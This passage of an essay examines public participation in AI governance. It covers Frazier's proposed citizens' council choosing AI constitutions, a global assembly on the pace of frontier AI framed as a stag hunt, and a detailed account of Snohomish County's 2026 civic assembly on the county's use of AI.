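According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta committed to publishing more about how it uses the results, and the lab planned calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to explain Meta's response. These calls are a good opportunity to collect a second set of ratings, because people who praised the event in 2023 might rate it differently after hearing what came of it.

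### Proposals to move decisions away from developers

Reporting back makes a company more accountable, but the company still decides. Frazier proposes giving part of the decision to a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans. After three months of briefing on AI, they would serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Developers could refuse, but Frazier expects few to give up the business and many private customers to come to want the same standard.

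Members would select constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. Without the public route, the Council might only be choosing between documents that companies and experts had already found acceptable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would analyse the candidates, evaluate models trained on them and probably help to prepare the briefing. It could sway members who had learned about AI largely from its materials, even though it would not choose the constitutions itself.

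Choosing three constitutions could protect minorities, depending on how the Council votes. If it fills each place by a separate majority vote, the same 51 members could choose all three. If each member casts one vote and the top three constitutions win, any constitution with 26 votes is guaranteed a place, because four constitutions with 26 votes each would need 104 voters. Even then, a developer could ignore the minority's choice and train on one of the other two.

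Frazier's plan has advantages over a company survey. A developer couldn't simply set aside the consequences of the Council's choice, and the federal evaluations would cover the tested-behaviour stage. Frazier's plan has less reach than Abiri's, which would apply to the most advanced models in a jurisdiction whether or not the government buys them. Both plans leave out people in other countries who use the same models.

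Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026). The assembly would consider how fast companies should develop the most advanced AI, rather than how a chatbot should behave.

They compare the race to build AI to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone, which is a smaller but certain meal. If one leaves, the stag escapes. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and staying after someone else leaves is worth nothing. A hunter who thinks the others will stay with probability *p* should stay only if

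$$4p > 3$$

so only if *p* is above 75%. Likewise, a company or country that would prefer a shared slowdown may keep racing because it doesn't trust its rivals to slow down.

Landemore and Tang argue that the solution is assurance, which requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators with access to the companies' systems could provide part of the verification. But if the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds, a rival government has little reason to believe the evaluators' reports.

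This makes perceived legitimacy more important than it is in a company survey. An assembly can help to stop the race only if the competitors trust it, regardless of whether it has the right to decide. Ratings from its members would be almost irrelevant. The useful measure would be whether officials in Washington and Beijing, and staff at rival companies, became more confident that the others would hold back. An assembly could be representative, well run and popular with the public without increasing that confidence.

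### Snohomish County's assembly

Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, has tried a process in which an elected government makes the final decision. HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) reports that the county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to ask a civic assembly (another name for a citizens' assembly) how the county should use AI in its own work. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly over three weekends in May and June 2026.

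*A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that Civic Genius mailed 15,000 invitations and recruited 40 residents for an assembly. Of those, 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. The article was written in partnership with Civic Marketplace, a company whose chief executive spoke at the assembly. Describing the assembly as 40 people is accurate for recruitment but not for the final recommendations. Any ratings collected at the end would also miss the 11 who left or never came.

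Members did not control the question, even though the process had an outside organiser. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, members learned early on that the county already used many AI tools, including one that helps emergency call operators decide what to ask. One member asked why they were there if the county was already using AI. Another, Hillary Moralez, said she had arrived hoping to stop the county's use of AI but came to understand that this was "not an option" (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*).

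Jessica Rhodes, who also took part, complained that the facilitators dismissed environmental concerns. The organisers replied that they had to focus on the question they were trying to answer for the council. Both sides have a point. An assembly with no limits might produce nothing the council could use, but whoever sets the limits has already made part of the decision. Showing members the list of existing tools annoyed them, but it was good practice because those who later approved of the process knew how many decisions the county had already made.

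Members voted anonymously, and each recommendation needed 80% support. They passed 35 of more than 50 recommendations. With 29 voters, passing took 24 votes, so a recommendation could pass with five people opposed but not with six. One passed unanimously, and seven others had over 95% support, meaning one dissenter each. If everyone voted every time, the remaining 27 each had between two and five opponents. We can't tell from the percentages whether the same few people kept losing.

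Some of the recommendations are easy to check. One is that the county should tell residents immediately when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone could test this by contacting the county. Another is that the county should "consider" the budget implications, and it would be hard to prove that it hadn't. An AI company's process will produce both kinds of recommendation, so before participants vote, organisers should ask them what would count as carrying out each one.

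The council had agreed in advance only to receive the recommendations and respond to them, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. HeraldNet expected the response to follow public hearings and explain which proposals the council would and wouldn't implement, and why. This is more than OpenAI or Meta promised their participants, and residents who are unhappy with the response can vote against the councillors. Councillor Jared Mead told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed the recommendations away.

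The assembly's final report went to the council on 8 July 2026. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*, reported the council's recognition of the work a few days later, which is different from adopting the proposals. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a notice for an event with Mead and others on 2 November, describes the assembly's vote but mentions no council decision. If the council has since adopted any of the 35 recommendations, the decision has attracted little attention.

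On 24 June, between the assembly's last weekend and the presentation of its report, the council imposed a six-month moratorium on new and expanded data centres in the parts of the county outside its cities. Snohomish County Council's *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026* gives the reasons as gaps in the county's land-use rules, proposals for data centres in the region, and data centres' demands on land, energy and water. It doesn't mention the assembly. Assembly members had discussed data centres, but that and the timing are not enough to credit them with the moratorium.
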